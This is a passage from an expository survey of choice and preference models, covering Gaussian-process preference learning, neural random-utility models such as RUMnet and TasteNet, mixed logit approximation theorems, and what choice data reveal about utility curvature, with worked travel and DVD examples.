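Chu and Ghahramani choose the length scale and noise level that maximize the evidence, which is the probability of the recorded choices averaged over all functions in the prior. The evidence is usually highest at an intermediate length scale. A very long length scale allows only gently varying functions, which may all fit badly, while a very short one spreads the prior over so many irregular functions that few of them fit.

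The normal approximation is symmetric, but the true posterior is skewed. In the example with one comparison, the posterior for the difference between 20 and 15 degrees is a bell curve with its left half cut off. Benavoli and Azzimonti instead use the exact posterior, which they and others have shown to be a skewed version of a Gaussian process, and compute predictions by sampling from it. They report that sampling is more accurate than the symmetric approximations.

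### Predictions that allow for uncertainty

For a new pair of options r and s, the Laplace approximation gives

P(r over s) = Φ((mᵣ − mₛ) / √(2σ² + v)),

where mᵣ and mₛ are the posterior means of the two utilities and v is the posterior variance of their difference. Suppose the means differ by 1 and 2σ² is also 1. If the analyst knows the utilities exactly, v is 0 and the probability is 0.84. If v is 3, the probability is only 0.69. A fitted formula with fixed weights has no such correction, so it can give a confident prediction for an option unlike any in the data.

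The variance also shows which question would be most informative next. Preferential Bayesian optimization uses this to search for a person's favourite option with few comparisons. But the resulting utility can be hard to interpret because it is a curve or surface with no short formula, so *DT-PBO* (2025) proposes replacing the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which people can read as a set of rules.

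### The kernel as an assumption about shape

Benavoli and Azzimonti show that a linear utility is itself a special case. If each weight βᵢ has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance σᵢ², the utilities of two options have the covariance

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ σᵢ² xᵢ x′ᵢ.

An analyst who uses this kernel fits a linear utility. With several attributes, the smooth kernel from the temperature example becomes a product of one factor per attribute, each with its own length scale. The product allows interactions, because two options have similar utilities only if they are close on every attribute that matters. Summing the per-attribute kernels instead of multiplying them gives an additive utility.

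Benavoli and Azzimonti applied both the linear and the smooth kernel to 679 choices of how to travel between Montreal and Toronto. With the linear kernel, the estimated prior variance of the weight on service frequency was about zero, so frequency appeared irrelevant. With the smooth kernel, frequency had the shortest length scale of the four attributes, so utility could change fastest with frequency. The results may differ because the data record a frequency of zero for cars. A linear utility must keep the same slope from zero to the frequencies of trains and planes, while a flexible one can treat the car as a special case. If so, part of the apparent effect of frequency is a preference for driving.

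The smooth kernel also predicted 90 percent of held-out choices correctly, against 84 percent. In both models, however, Benavoli and Azzimonti treated each choice among four modes as three independent comparisons between the chosen mode and a rejected one. The comparisons are not independent if each mode's utility has its own noise, because when a traveller chose the car, anything that raised its utility that day affected all three.

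They simulated 80 comparisons in which each temperature had a single random disturbance, as if from draughts in the house. A model that treated the comparisons as independent fitted the disturbances as if they were part of the utility, and its range of uncertainty was much too narrow. A model with one shared disturbance per temperature did better.

A utility function, however flexible, puts all options in a single ranking, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* challenges the assumption that a single ranking exists. Its more general model learns a function of two options, like the one in Youmbi's test.

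### Neural networks as learned breakpoints

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear function max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a small network gives the traveller choosing between bus and train the utility

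V = −0.05 × minutes + 0.03 × max(0, minutes − 60) − 0.2 × euros.

Each minute subtracts 0.05 from the utility up to an hour and 0.02 after that. The train's 15-minute saving is worth 0.75 on the original trip and 0.30 after she moves out of town, so the probability that she takes the train falls from 0.54 to 0.43. This utility is piecewise linear, but the analyst doesn't have to choose the 60-minute breakpoint, because training adjusts it along with the other weights.

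A unit can also combine attributes, as in max(0, minutes + 10 × euros − 80). This unit is active only when the trip is long or expensive enough, so the effect of an extra minute depends on the fare, an interaction that nobody specified. A network of this type, however many units it has, divides the possible options into regions and is linear within each one. Minutes trade for euros at a fixed rate inside a region, but the rate can change at its boundary.

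Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, write the linear logit model as a neural network with one layer, which applies the same weights to every alternative. The usual loss function for training a classifier is then the negative log-likelihood. An analyst can make the utility non-linear by adding layers, without changing the rest of the model.

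### A network for the whole utility

In the simplest design, one network N computes the entire systematic utility from an alternative's attributes x and the person's characteristics z:

V = N(x, z).

Aouad and Désir (2022) call this model DeepMNL in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*. It applies the same network separately to the bus, the train and the taxi, and the logit formula turns the three utilities into probabilities. A network that takes the attributes of all three at once could let the taxi's fare change the train's utility. But it would be an ordinary classifier, with no guarantee that its predictions agree with any random utility model.

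DeepMNL allows any continuous utility function but keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) among people with the same recorded characteristics. Adding layers to the network cannot change this, because IIA comes from the model's assumptions about the noise.

Preference training for language models uses the same design for pairs. A person compares two responses, a network gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the preference models resemble those for other objects, except that people compare sequences of states and actions. The network's final layer is often a weighted sum of features computed by earlier layers, which makes the score linear in those features. But the features are non-linear functions of the text, so the score is not linear in anything an analyst could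 measure directly, such as the length of a response.

### A network beside a linear part

When a network supplies the whole utility, willingness to pay is different at every point and no coefficient summarizes it. Sifringer and colleagues address this with the Learning Multinomial Logit (L-MNL), which splits the systematic utility of each alternative i in two:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(X; β) + rᵢ(Q; w).

The analyst specifies f, usually as a weighted sum, and a network with weights w computes r. The inputs X and Q must not share variables, since the network could otherwise account for effects that β is meant to measure.

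For the traveller, X could contain times and fares, and Q her age, her luggage and the purpose of her trip. Suppose the network adds 0.4 to the utility of the train for someone with a heavy suitcase and 0.1 for someone without. With the earlier coefficients, the train's lead of 0.15 rises to 0.55 with the suitcase and 0.25 without it. A saved minute is still worth 25 cents to both travellers. The analyst keeps a simple measure of the value of time without working out how luggage, age and purpose combine.

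The drawback is that utility remains linear in time and fare. The L-MNL can correct for complicated effects of other variables, but unless the analyst writes a curved effect of time into f, it cannot be used to test whether the hundredth minute matters less than the tenth.

Sifringer and colleagues fit both parts at once, which they contrast with an earlier method that Bentz and Merunka (2000) used to study brand choice. Bentz and Merunka first trained a network to detect non-linear effects, then added variables for those effects to an ordinary logit model. The enlarged model predicted slightly better than the original. Their method produces a readable formula, but someone has to recognize the shape of the effects in the trained network.

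### A network that produces taste weights

TasteNet places the network elsewhere. As Aouad and Désir write it, the systematic utility is

V = (β + N(z)) · x,

where the dot stands for a weighted sum over the attributes. The network converts a person's characteristics into adjustments to the weights. If it returns +0.1 for the fare of a high earner, the weight on a euro changes from −0.2 to −0.1, and a saved minute is worth 50 cents instead of 25.

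This generalizes Bierlaire's model, in which the weight on cost varied with a power of income. The analyst no longer has to choose the power form, and several characteristics can affect the weight together. Utility is still linear in the attributes for any one person, so making both trips 80 minutes longer doesn't change the traveller's probability of taking the train in TasteNet. If the analyst included distance among the network's inputs, the weight on cost could be lower for longer journeys, as it was for the Swiss commuters.

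TasteNet also assigns the same weights to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. If two people of the same age and income feel differently about waiting, the model treats the difference as noise.

### Networks for what the analyst cannot observe

RUMnet, the model that Aouad and Désir propose, includes unrecorded influences on utility. It has K networks for hidden properties of alternatives, such as how crowded a train is, and another K for hidden characteristics of people, such as how much of a hurry they are in. Each network converts recorded attributes or characteristics into one possible set of hidden values. A further network then computes utility from the recorded and hidden values together:

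Vᵢ(a, b) = N(xᵢ, εₐ(xᵢ), z, ν_b(z)),

where a and b each run from 1 to K. For each of the K² combinations, RUMnet applies the logit formula, and it averages the results:

P(i) = (1/K²) Σₐ Σ_b exp(Vᵢ(a, b)) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ(a, b)).

With K = 5, eleven networks produce 25 sets of logit probabilities. They all share one set of utilities N, and only the hidden inputs change.

The average can violate IIA even though each set of probabilities obeys it. Suppose half of all travellers give the bus a utility of 2 and the train 0, and the other half do the reverse. Each mode then has a 50 percent share. If the operator adds a second, identical bus, a single logit model with equal utilities gives each alternative 33 percent. The average over the two groups gives the train 43 percent and each bus 29 percent, because most passengers on the new bus come from the old one.

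| Model | Systematic utility | Linear in the attributes for one person? | IIA among people with the same recorded characteristics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMNL | N(x, z) | no | yes |
| L-MNL, linear f | weighted sum plus r(Q) | yes, for those in the weighted sum | yes |
| TasteNet | (β + N(z)) · x | yes | yes |
| RUMnet | N(x, ε(x), z, ν(z)), with several versions of ε and ν | no | no |

RUMnet assumes that the hidden properties of alternatives are independent of the hidden characteristics of people, given the recorded properties and characteristics. This assumption could fail if a booking site shows quieter hotels to visitors whose browsing history suggests that they value quiet, and the analyst sees neither the noise levels nor the browsing history.

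### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Aouad and Désir prove that RUMnets can approximate every random utility model in a broad class as closely as desired. For any such model, some RUMnet gives choice probabilities within, say, one percentage point of the model's for every person, every alternative and every choice set of up to a fixed maximum size. The theorem requires that attributes and characteristics lie within bounded ranges, that utility be bounded and continuous, that hidden influences vary continuously with recorded attributes, and that exact ties have probability zero.

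The proof replaces the random hidden influences with a finite sample of them, then replaces each utility function in the sample with a neural network that is close to it everywhere. Small errors in utility can change a choice only when two alternatives are almost tied. Since exact ties have probability zero, ties close enough for the errors to reverse become rare as the errors shrink. The Gumbel noise in the logit formula also adds errors, but a network can make them negligible by multiplying all utilities by a large number.

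A sample that works for one choice set might fail for another, and there are infinitely many choice sets. Aouad and Désir therefore cover the range of possible attributes with finitely many small patches, show that one sample works for all of them, and use continuity to extend the result within each patch.

They also prove the converse, that any given RUMnet can be matched as closely as we like by some random utility model. RUMnet therefore has the limits of random utility as well as its flexibility. For example, it cannot reproduce the attraction effect.

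The theorem guarantees that a suitable RUMnet exists, but an analyst may not find it with the data available. A second result bounds how much worse the fitted model can do on new choices than on its training data. This bound doesn't grow with K, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training choices, and rises exponentially with the number of layers. By this measure, adding hidden types is less risky than making the networks deeper. The theorem concerns choice probabilities, not utilities, so two RUMnets can predict equally well but imply different utility curves.

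### Curvature and hidden differences in artificial data

Aouad and Désir tested the model on choices generated from known utilities. In each data set, 10,000 simulated customers each chose one of ten products, drawn from a total of 50. Each product had two numerical attributes and its own constant. They fitted versions of the model with a linear utility, a small network and a slightly larger one, and varied the number of hidden types.

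| True utility | Effect of a larger network | Effect of more hidden types |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, same for everyone | almost none | almost none |
| Quadratic with an interaction, same for everyone | predictions approached those of the true model | little |
| Linear, two groups with different weights | little | predictions improved |

The results suggest that choices can contain enough information to distinguish a curved utility function from a mixture of linear ones that differ between people. They also show that a large network need not do worse when the true utility is linear. Early stopping, which ends training before the model starts to fit noise, kept the network's predictions close to those of the true model.

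The quadratic case is weaker evidence than it looks. If each product's two attributes stay fixed, a linear utility with a separate constant for every product can reproduce any utilities for those 50 products. The linear version's worse predictions would then reflect how well training found the constants, not what the formula can represent. A test on new products, which have no estimated constants, would measure more directly whether the network had learned the curve. In a further experiment, Aouad and Désir found a strong correlation between learned and true utilities, but the learned slope could still be wrong where there are few data.

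### Networks that cannot reverse a preference

In an ordinary neural network, the estimated utility can rise with the fare over some range, as it did with flight time in the quadratic fit to the Boeing data. To prevent this, some models that combine networks with random utility constrain the direction of each attribute's effect, according to *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

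One way to do this is to restrict the weights. The modeller first codes an attribute so that higher is better, for example by using minus the fare. If every weight on every path from that attribute to the output is zero or positive, and the function in each unit never decreases, raising the attribute can never lower utility. Attributes without a clear best direction, such as carriage temperature, can keep unrestricted weights in the first layer.

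The restriction can exclude more than the analyst intends. A network of rectified linear units with no negative weights after the first layer is always convex, so its slope can never decrease. Each further yuan for a patient would then have to add at least as much utility as the last, but the medical students' choices showed that it added less. Units with an S-shaped function avoid this problem because a sum of S-curves can flatten out as well as steepen.

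An analyst can also leave the weights free and penalize slopes in the wrong direction during training. This is easier to add to an existing model, but it controls the slope only at the points checked during training. Both methods assume that people's utility moves in only one direction as an attribute increases. A model in which utility must fall with price would therefore treat the Chilean consumers' preference for more expensive olive oil, up to a certain price, as noise.

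### Learning how characteristics depend on one another

The models so far take a person's characteristics as given. Yun and colleagues argue that this is a problem for policy forecasts, because changing one characteristic may change others. Suppose the income of a group of travellers rises. A standard simulation changes their income but leaves car ownership as it was, although some of them would buy a car.

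Their model, Neural-BSL, learns a network of arrows between characteristics, such as one from income to car ownership, while it learns the utility. The arrows cannot form a loop. They also determine which products of characteristics can adjust the weights on attributes such as travel time, so the choices influence which arrows the model learns. To simulate a rise in income, the model first updates everything downstream of income, then recalculates the utilities and the choice probabilities.

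For example, suppose the utility of driving increases by 0.01 per thousand euros of income and is 1.5 higher for people who own a car. Raising income by 10,000 euros adds 0.10 directly. If the higher income also raises the share of car owners from 60 to 70 percent, the average utility of driving increases by a further 0.15. The standard simulation would miss this second increase, which is more than half of the total change.

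Yun and colleagues tested Neural-BSL on a survey of travellers in Seoul and on recorded trips in London. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary logit model and machine learning methods, but its policy forecasts differed. Predictive accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer those forecasts. The arrows come from observational data, in which income and car ownership can be associated because income affects ownership, because owning a car gives access to better-paid jobs, or because both depend on something unrecorded. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs outside knowledge or data from an actual change in income.

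## Can differences between people take the place of a non-linear utility?

DeepMNL uses a neural network to compute the whole utility, so utility can take almost any shape, but the model still satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Analysts who want to avoid IIA usually let the utility function vary between people instead. Many of them then keep each person's utility linear in the attributes, expecting a rich enough mixture of linear utilities to reproduce any pattern of choices.

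### Why curvature leaves IIA intact

Let V be any function of an alternative's own attributes, and divide the logit probability of alternative i by that of alternative j. Both have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(V(xᵢ)) / exp(V(xⱼ)) = exp(V(xᵢ) − V(xⱼ)).

The attributes of the other alternatives don't appear on the right-hand side, so a non-linear V changes the value of the ratio but doesn't make it depend on those alternatives.

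A new alternative therefore still takes the same proportion of each existing alternative's share. Steenburgh (2008), in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, points out that this holds whatever attributes the new alternative has. For example, a new laptop draws the same proportion of its sales from a given competitor whether it is light and expensive or heavy and cheap.

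The best-known illustration has a red bus and a blue bus. In the version in Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, travel time is the only attribute, and it is the same for the car and the bus. With only a blue bus, the logit model gives each mode a 50 percent share. If the operator adds an identical red bus, all three alternatives have the same utility, so each gets a third. The car's share falls from 50 to 33 percent, although drivers have no new reason to switch. A more plausible forecast is 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus. Using the logarithm of time, a spline or a neural network would not change the logit shares, because equal attributes give equal utilities under any function.

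Steenburgh credits the buses to McFadden (1974) and an earlier example, about Beethoven and Debussy, to Debreu (1960).

An analyst can avoid IIA by letting each alternative's utility depend on the attributes of all the others. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, note that this "mother logit" can approximate any choice probabilities that vary continuously with the attributes, but may not be a random utility model.

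### Noise that similar alternatives share

Another remedy is to change the noise, as the nested logit model does. It puts similar alternatives in groups called nests, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the noise is within a nest. For a car on its own and a nest of two buses, all with equal systematic utility, the car's share is

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ).

With λ = 1, the noise is independent and the car gets the logit share of one third. With λ = 0.5 it gets 41 percent, and as λ approaches 0 its share approaches one half. IIA still holds between alternatives in the same nest. The analyst also has to decide which alternatives belong in the same nest.

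The probit model allows any pattern of correlation, but its choice probabilities are slow to compute. In *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, Huch and Keane (2026) train a neural network once to approximate them from the systematic utilities and the correlations. An analyst can then change the utility function without retraining the network. Their method also handles a logit model with correlated Gumbel noise.

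### Giving people different weights

Mixed logit keeps independent Gumbel noise and lets the weights β vary across the population:

P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)] dm(β),

where m is the distribution of weights and β·x is the weighted sum. As in RUMnet, averaging over different people breaks IIA. Suppose half of all travellers are hurried, with weights of −0.15 per minute and −0.1 per euro. The other half are thrifty, with weights of −0.02 and −0.4. They choose between the bus (40 minutes, 2 euros) and the train (25 minutes, 5 euros), and then a taxi (15 minutes, 12 euros) becomes available.

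| | Hurried: before → after | Thrifty: before → after | Everyone: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 88% → 30% | 29% → 28% | 58% → 29% |
| Bus | 12% → 4% | 71% → 70% | 42% → 37% |
| Taxi | 0% → 66% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 34% |

When the taxi is added, the ratio of train to bus stays the same within each group, at about 7 for the hurried and 0.41 for the thrifty. In the whole population it falls from 1.39 to 0.79, because the taxi takes most of its passengers from the hurried, who had mostly taken the train.

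The mixture therefore relaxes IIA for the population but not for any one person, as Huch and Keane stress. They used data on household purchases of laundry detergent to test whether this matters. Even after letting tastes vary richly between households, they strongly rejected independent noise on each purchase occasion. Allowing the noise to be correlated materially changed the forecasts of which products buyers would switch to. Mixed logit also remains a random utility model, so it cannot reproduce the attraction effect.

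Mixing also does not help if the attributes do not distinguish the alternatives. In Bierlaire's example, letting the weight on travel time vary between people leaves all three shares at one third, because everyone still gives the car and both buses the same utility. The analyst has to add an attribute that equals 1 for a bus and 0 for a car. If its weight is +5 for half the population and −5 for the other half, the car's share falls only from 50 to 49.5 percent when the red bus is added. McFadden and Train note that a random weight on such an indicator acts as an extra noise term, so mixing can also represent the correlated noise of a nest.

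### The theorem of McFadden and Train

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate as closely as desired the choice probabilities of any random utility model in a very broad class. The conditions, which include bounded attributes and continuous utility, are much the same as those in the later theorem on RUMnet.

The vector x in the theorem, however, contains functions of the attributes and of the person's characteristics, not just the attributes as measured. The theorem guarantees only that some finite list of suitable functions exists. In the proof, McFadden and Train approximate the true utility by a polynomial whose coefficients vary with people's tastes. These coefficients are the random weights, and the powers and products of the attributes are the entries of x.

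Suppose each passenger has an ideal carriage temperature a, and their utility from a carriage at temperature x is −(x − a)². This expands to 2a·x − x², plus a constant that is the same for every carriage and so doesn't affect the choice. A mixed logit model can represent these passengers with a weight of 2a on temperature, which differs between people, and a weight of −1 on its square. Without the square, every passenger's systematic utility is highest in either the hottest or the coldest carriage. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that differences between people make curvature unnecessary, because its construction includes the curved terms.

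McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem doesn't specify how many terms to include or which distribution of weights to use, but they cite simulation studies in which fairly simple mixtures captured complex differences between people. Huch and Keane object that in practice nobody knows the right functions or the right distribution. They add that mixed models with normal noise have the same approximation property, so the property is no special reason to prefer mixed logit.

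### Three carriages and one attribute

Three alternatives are enough to show how linear weights fail. Suppose carriages at 18, 20 and 22 degrees differ only in temperature, coded as 0, 1 and 2. With a linear weight β, their utilities are 0, β and 2β. The middle carriage's utility is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. Of the six possible rankings, linear weights produce only two, from coldest to hottest and from hottest to coldest.

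The logit formula gives the middle carriage the probability

P(middle) = exp(β) / (1 + exp(β) + exp(2β)) = 1 / (exp(−β) + 1 + exp(β)).

Since exp(β) + exp(−β) is never less than 2, this probability is at most one third for every β. Averaging over β can't raise it above one third, whatever the distribution of weights. If nearly all passengers chose the carriage at 20 degrees, a linear mixed logit would still predict that at least two thirds of them choose another one.

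A squared term removes the limit. With V = 5 × (2x − x²), the utilities are 0, 5 and 0, and the middle carriage gets 98.7 percent of choices. The analyst can produce all six rankings by varying the weights on x and x².

Many analysts would instead add a constant, often called a fixed effect, to the utility of the middle carriage. The constant can match the carriage's share, but it is the same for everyone, so the middle carriage's utility lies either above the average of the other two for every passenger or below it for every passenger. If half the passengers like the middle carriage best and the other half like it least, a single constant cannot represent both groups, whereas a weight on the squared term can be negative for one half and positive for the other.

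### How many attributes are enough

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026), first circulated in 2022, gives the general condition. Chang, Narita and Saito consider choices from a finite list of alternatives and from smaller sets drawn from it, including all pairs and trios. A model with random weights can approximate every random utility model across these choice sets if and only if the alternatives' attribute vectors are affinely independent.

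Vectors are affinely independent if none of them equals a weighted average of the others, where the averaging weights must sum to 1 but may be negative. The three carriages fail because 1 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 2. Any three alternatives described by one number fail, since three points on a line are never affinely independent. With two attributes, three alternatives pass unless they lie on a line, but four always fail. In general, with K attributes and J alternatives, the condition fails whenever

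K < J − 1.

If K is at least J − 1, it fails only by coincidence. Chang and colleagues warn that such coincidences are more likely when attributes are coded as zeros and ones, so in that case the analyst should check the vectors directly.

The proof that the condition is sufficient uses the fact that every random utility model on a finite list is equivalent to a population in which each person has a strict ranking and the shares of the rankings are fixed. Affine independence guarantees that, for every ranking, some vector of weights puts the alternatives in that order. Multiplying those weights by a large number makes the noise negligible, so the model's choices almost always match the ranking. Mixing the scaled weights in the same shares as the rankings then reproduces the population's choices almost exactly.

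If the condition fails, linear weights cannot produce at least one ranking of the alternatives. Chang and colleagues prove that no distribution of weights can closely approximate a population split between that ranking and its reverse, even with a constant for each alternative. Their proof covers a wide class of noise distributions, including the Gumbel and the normal, so switching from mixed logit to a probit model with random weights doesn't help.

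### Four DVDs and two attributes

Chang and colleagues applied the theorem to data on DVD sales. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the four most expensive of the 15 products and two attributes that earlier work had found to predict choices best.

| DVD | Average price per disc | Helpful review votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.77 | 462 |
| 2 | 7.67 | 20 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 496 |
| 4 | 13.23 | 8,424 |

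With four products, linear weights need at least three attributes to produce all 24 possible rankings. With two attributes, they can produce only 12. The two weights define a direction, and as that direction turns through a full circle, each pair of products ties twice and swaps places each time. Four products form six pairs, so a full turn contains 12 swaps and passes through 12 rankings.

Plotting the four DVDs by price and votes explains most of the missing rankings. The line from DVD 1 to DVD 3 crosses the line from DVD 2 to DVD 4. At the crossing point, a linear utility must be an average of the utilities of 1 and 3, and also an average of the utilities of 2 and 4. DVDs 1 and 3 therefore cannot both rank above 2 and 4, nor the reverse. This excludes eight rankings, and the exact positions of the points exclude four more.

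Chang and colleagues measured how close a linear mixed logit without constants could come to each of these 12 rankings. To calculate the distance, they summed the squared errors in the choice probabilities for each choice set, averaged the sums over the sets and took the square root. They report distances between 0.39 and 0.69, but at least one of these is too high. The ranking 2, 4, 3, 1 has a published distance of 0.69, yet an equal mixture of the rankings 2, 3, 1, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1, both of which linear weights can produce, is only 0.55 away. The theorem implies that some error must remain, but the search algorithms evidently didn't always find the smallest possible error.

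The limits on switching are easier to interpret. Chang and colleagues removed one product at a time and computed the largest share of all customers who could switch from it to another given product, under any distribution of linear weights.

| Switch | Largest possible share of customers |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 13.8% |
| From 3 to 1 | 25.0% |
| From 2 to 4 | 11.1% |
| From 4 to 2 | 30.3% |
| Any other pair | at least 99.9% |

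If all the weights were zero and people chose at random, removing one of the four products would raise each remaining share from a quarter to a third, a gain of 8.3 points. Even the most favourable distribution of tastes therefore adds less than 3 points to the share that random choice would move from DVD 2 to DVD 4. Freely chosen constants remove the limit for any single pair, but the same constants must then apply to everyone.

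### Which product should the shop drop?

Chang and colleagues use these limits in a made-up example. A shop sells products 1, 2 and 3, and option 4 now stands for buying nothing. Half the customers rank the options 3, 4, 1, 2. A quarter rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, and the other quarter 2, 4, 3, 1. Product 3 earns the most, followed by 1 and then 2. The shop must drop either product 1 or product 2.

Dropping product 1 is better than dropping product 2. The customers who wanted product 1 would buy product 3 instead, which earns more, while those who wanted product 2 would leave without buying anything.

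To see what recommendation a linear mixed logit might lead to, suppose the three products earn 10, 6 and 5 euros per customer, and the model matches the shop's current sales. The table applies the limits of 13.8 and 11.1 percent to the model's forecasts.

| Product dropped | True profit per customer | Range of possible forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 euros | 6.25 to 8.19 euros |
| 2 | 6.50 euros | 7.33 to 9.00 euros |

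Neither range contains the true profit. The model underestimates the profit from dropping product 1 because it can predict only a few of that product's buyers switching to product 3. It overestimates the profit from dropping product 2 because it can predict only a few of that product's buyers leaving. The ranges overlap, so the model could still lead to the right decision, but it may well lead to the wrong one.

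Constants for each product don't solve the problem here. The second group puts 1 and 3 above 2 and 4, while the third group does the opposite. A constant that is the same for everyone can allow one of these patterns only by excluding the other.

The example is stylised. It gives the option of buying nothing the same price and review votes as DVD 4, and Chang and colleagues chose the groups to expose the model's weakness. It shows that a shop can lose money this way, but it isn't evidence that any shop has.

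### From two terms to five

The remedy is to add curved terms. With second-order terms, the two DVD attributes become five:

price, votes, price², votes² and price × votes.

The five terms are more than the three required, and Chang and colleagues confirm that the four DVDs are affinely independent in these terms. The distance then falls to zero for all 24 rankings, and the model can represent product 1's buyers switching to product 3 and product 2's buyers leaving the shop. One extra term would be enough if the four DVDs, plotted in three dimensions, did not all lie in one plane.

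The number of terms must be at least one less than the number of products, so five terms are enough for at most six products. All 15 DVDs would need 14 terms, which two attributes provide only if the analyst includes all their powers and cross-products up to the fourth order. In markets for groceries or cars, with hundreds of alternatives, the condition will usually fail. Chang and colleagues tested the linear model on ten DVDs with three attributes, for which linear weights can produce at most 1,742 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. They drew 100 rankings at random, and the model's distance from each was at least 0.3.

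They recommend using a criterion such as the AIC, or predictions on held-out choices, to decide how many terms to include, rather than adding terms until the condition holds. The condition is also stricter than many applications need, because it covers every conceivable ranking. If the analyst can rule out some rankings as unreasonable, linear weights only need to produce the rest. In a market where everyone agrees which attributes are desirable and nobody prefers an intermediate level, far fewer terms may be enough.

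When the choice set never changes, a linear mixture can match any shares if no alternative's attributes are a weighted average of the others' with non-negative weights. If each alternative has its own constant, one set of attribute weights for everyone is enough. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with 1,182 anglers who fished from the beach, a pier, a private boat or a charter boat, described by price and catch rate. They repeatedly fitted models to half of the anglers and predicted the shares of the four modes in the other half. A linear mixture of four groups had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.058 for an ordinary logit model and 0.048 for a logit model with constants.

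Yet if the beach closed, no linear mixed logit without constants could predict that more than 12 percent of all anglers would move from the beach to a private boat. The limit does not show in the predicted shares, because every angler in the data could choose among all four modes.

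## What can choice data reveal about the shape of a utility function?

As the anglers example suggests, two models can fit the same choices but make different predictions about choices nobody has observed. The curvature of utility is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Whether it is identifiable depends on which options people compare and what the analyst assumes about the noise.

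### The zero and the unit of utility

Choices depend only on utility differences relative to the size of the noise, so no amount of choice data can determine where the zero of utility lies or separate the unit of utility from the size of the noise.

Analysts set the zero point and unit of utility by convention. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) sets the utility of buying nothing to zero. The statistics package Stata fixes the zero point by leaving out one alternative's constant, so with five alternatives it estimates four constants, plus four weights for each personal characteristic such as income. To set the unit, most analysts fix the spread of the noise. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, instead divides utility by the weight on money, which turns every other weight into a willingness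 to pay.

In an additive utility, an analyst has to fix the zero of each function separately, because moving a constant from the function for time to the function for price doesn't change their sum. The functions share one unit, however, so an analyst who doubles the function for time must also double the function for price and the noise to keep the choice probabilities the same.

The choice of zero and unit for utility does not affect the shape of the function. If the tenth minute reduces a traveller's utility three times as much as the hundredth, that ratio is the same whichever zero and unit are used.

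The unit of utility matters when an analyst compares two groups, because each estimated weight is the strength of a preference divided by the size of the noise in the group's choices. Suppose the weight per minute of travel is −0.10 for commuters and −0.05 for tourists. Travel time may bother tourists less, or their choices may be noisier. If the weights per euro are −0.2 for commuters and −0.1 for tourists, noise alone can explain the difference, because both groups would pay 50 cents to save a minute.

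### Choices without noise

Suppose a traveller's choices contain no noise, and she always takes the shorter of two trips that cost the same. Utilities of −t, −t² and −ln t, where t is travel time, all predict this, so her choices reveal how she ranks trips, but not the curvature of her utility function. In general, any increasing transformation of a utility function leaves every noiseless choice unchanged.

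Fares add some information about the shape of a traveller's utility. Suppose she would pay at most 3 euros on top of a 2-euro fare to cut her trip from 45 minutes to 30, and the same to cut it from 30 minutes to 20. If her utility is additive, meaning a sum of one function per attribute, each cut raises it by as much as a fare increase from 2 to 5 euros lowers it. Fifteen minutes on the longer trip therefore count as much as ten on the shorter one, so her utility is curved in time. This conclusion relies on additivity, because the exponential of her utility would predict the same choices but would not be additive.

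Surveys seldom find the exact price at which someone is indifferent, so noiseless choices usually give only bounds on it. If the traveller takes the train (25 minutes, 5 euros) over the bus (40 minutes, 2 euros), saving 15 minutes is worth at least 3 euros to her. If she also takes the train over the taxi (15 minutes, 12 euros), saving 10 minutes is worth at most 7 euros. If her utility is linear, each minute is worth between 20 and 70 cents.

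Banzhaf computes bounds of this kind without assuming a linear utility or a noise distribution. The method requires only that utility is continuous, is quasi-concave (a mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either), rises with money, and never falls as the other attributes increase. In a survey about repairing acid-rain damage in the Southern Appalachians, the average household's willingness to pay for one set of improvements lay between 44 and 210 dollars. A mixed logit model gave 49 dollars, and the bounds suggest how much of that precision came from the model's assumptions.

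Where a household's answers contradicted one another, Banzhaf added the smallest adjustments that would reconcile them. These averaged about 75 cents, compared with about 75 dollars of noise in the mixed logit, and 97 percent of observations needed none. But because the adjustments were made as small as possible, their size does not show that people choose with so little noise.

### What choice probabilities add

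Baccelli and Mongin (2016) interpret the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes as opposing the view, held by many economists, that utility only ranks options. They do so partly because he studied how choice probabilities can give meaning to utility differences.

If the noise is known to be Gumbel, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals their utility difference. With unlimited data, an analyst could therefore compare every level of an attribute with one baseline and plot these logarithms to see the shape of the utility function, without choosing a formula for it. *Semiparametric Estimation of Monotone and Concave Utility Functions for Polychotomous Choice Models* (Matzkin, 1991) proposes a method for estimating utility when the noise distribution is known up to a few parameters. The only assumptions it makes about utility are properties such as being increasing and concave.

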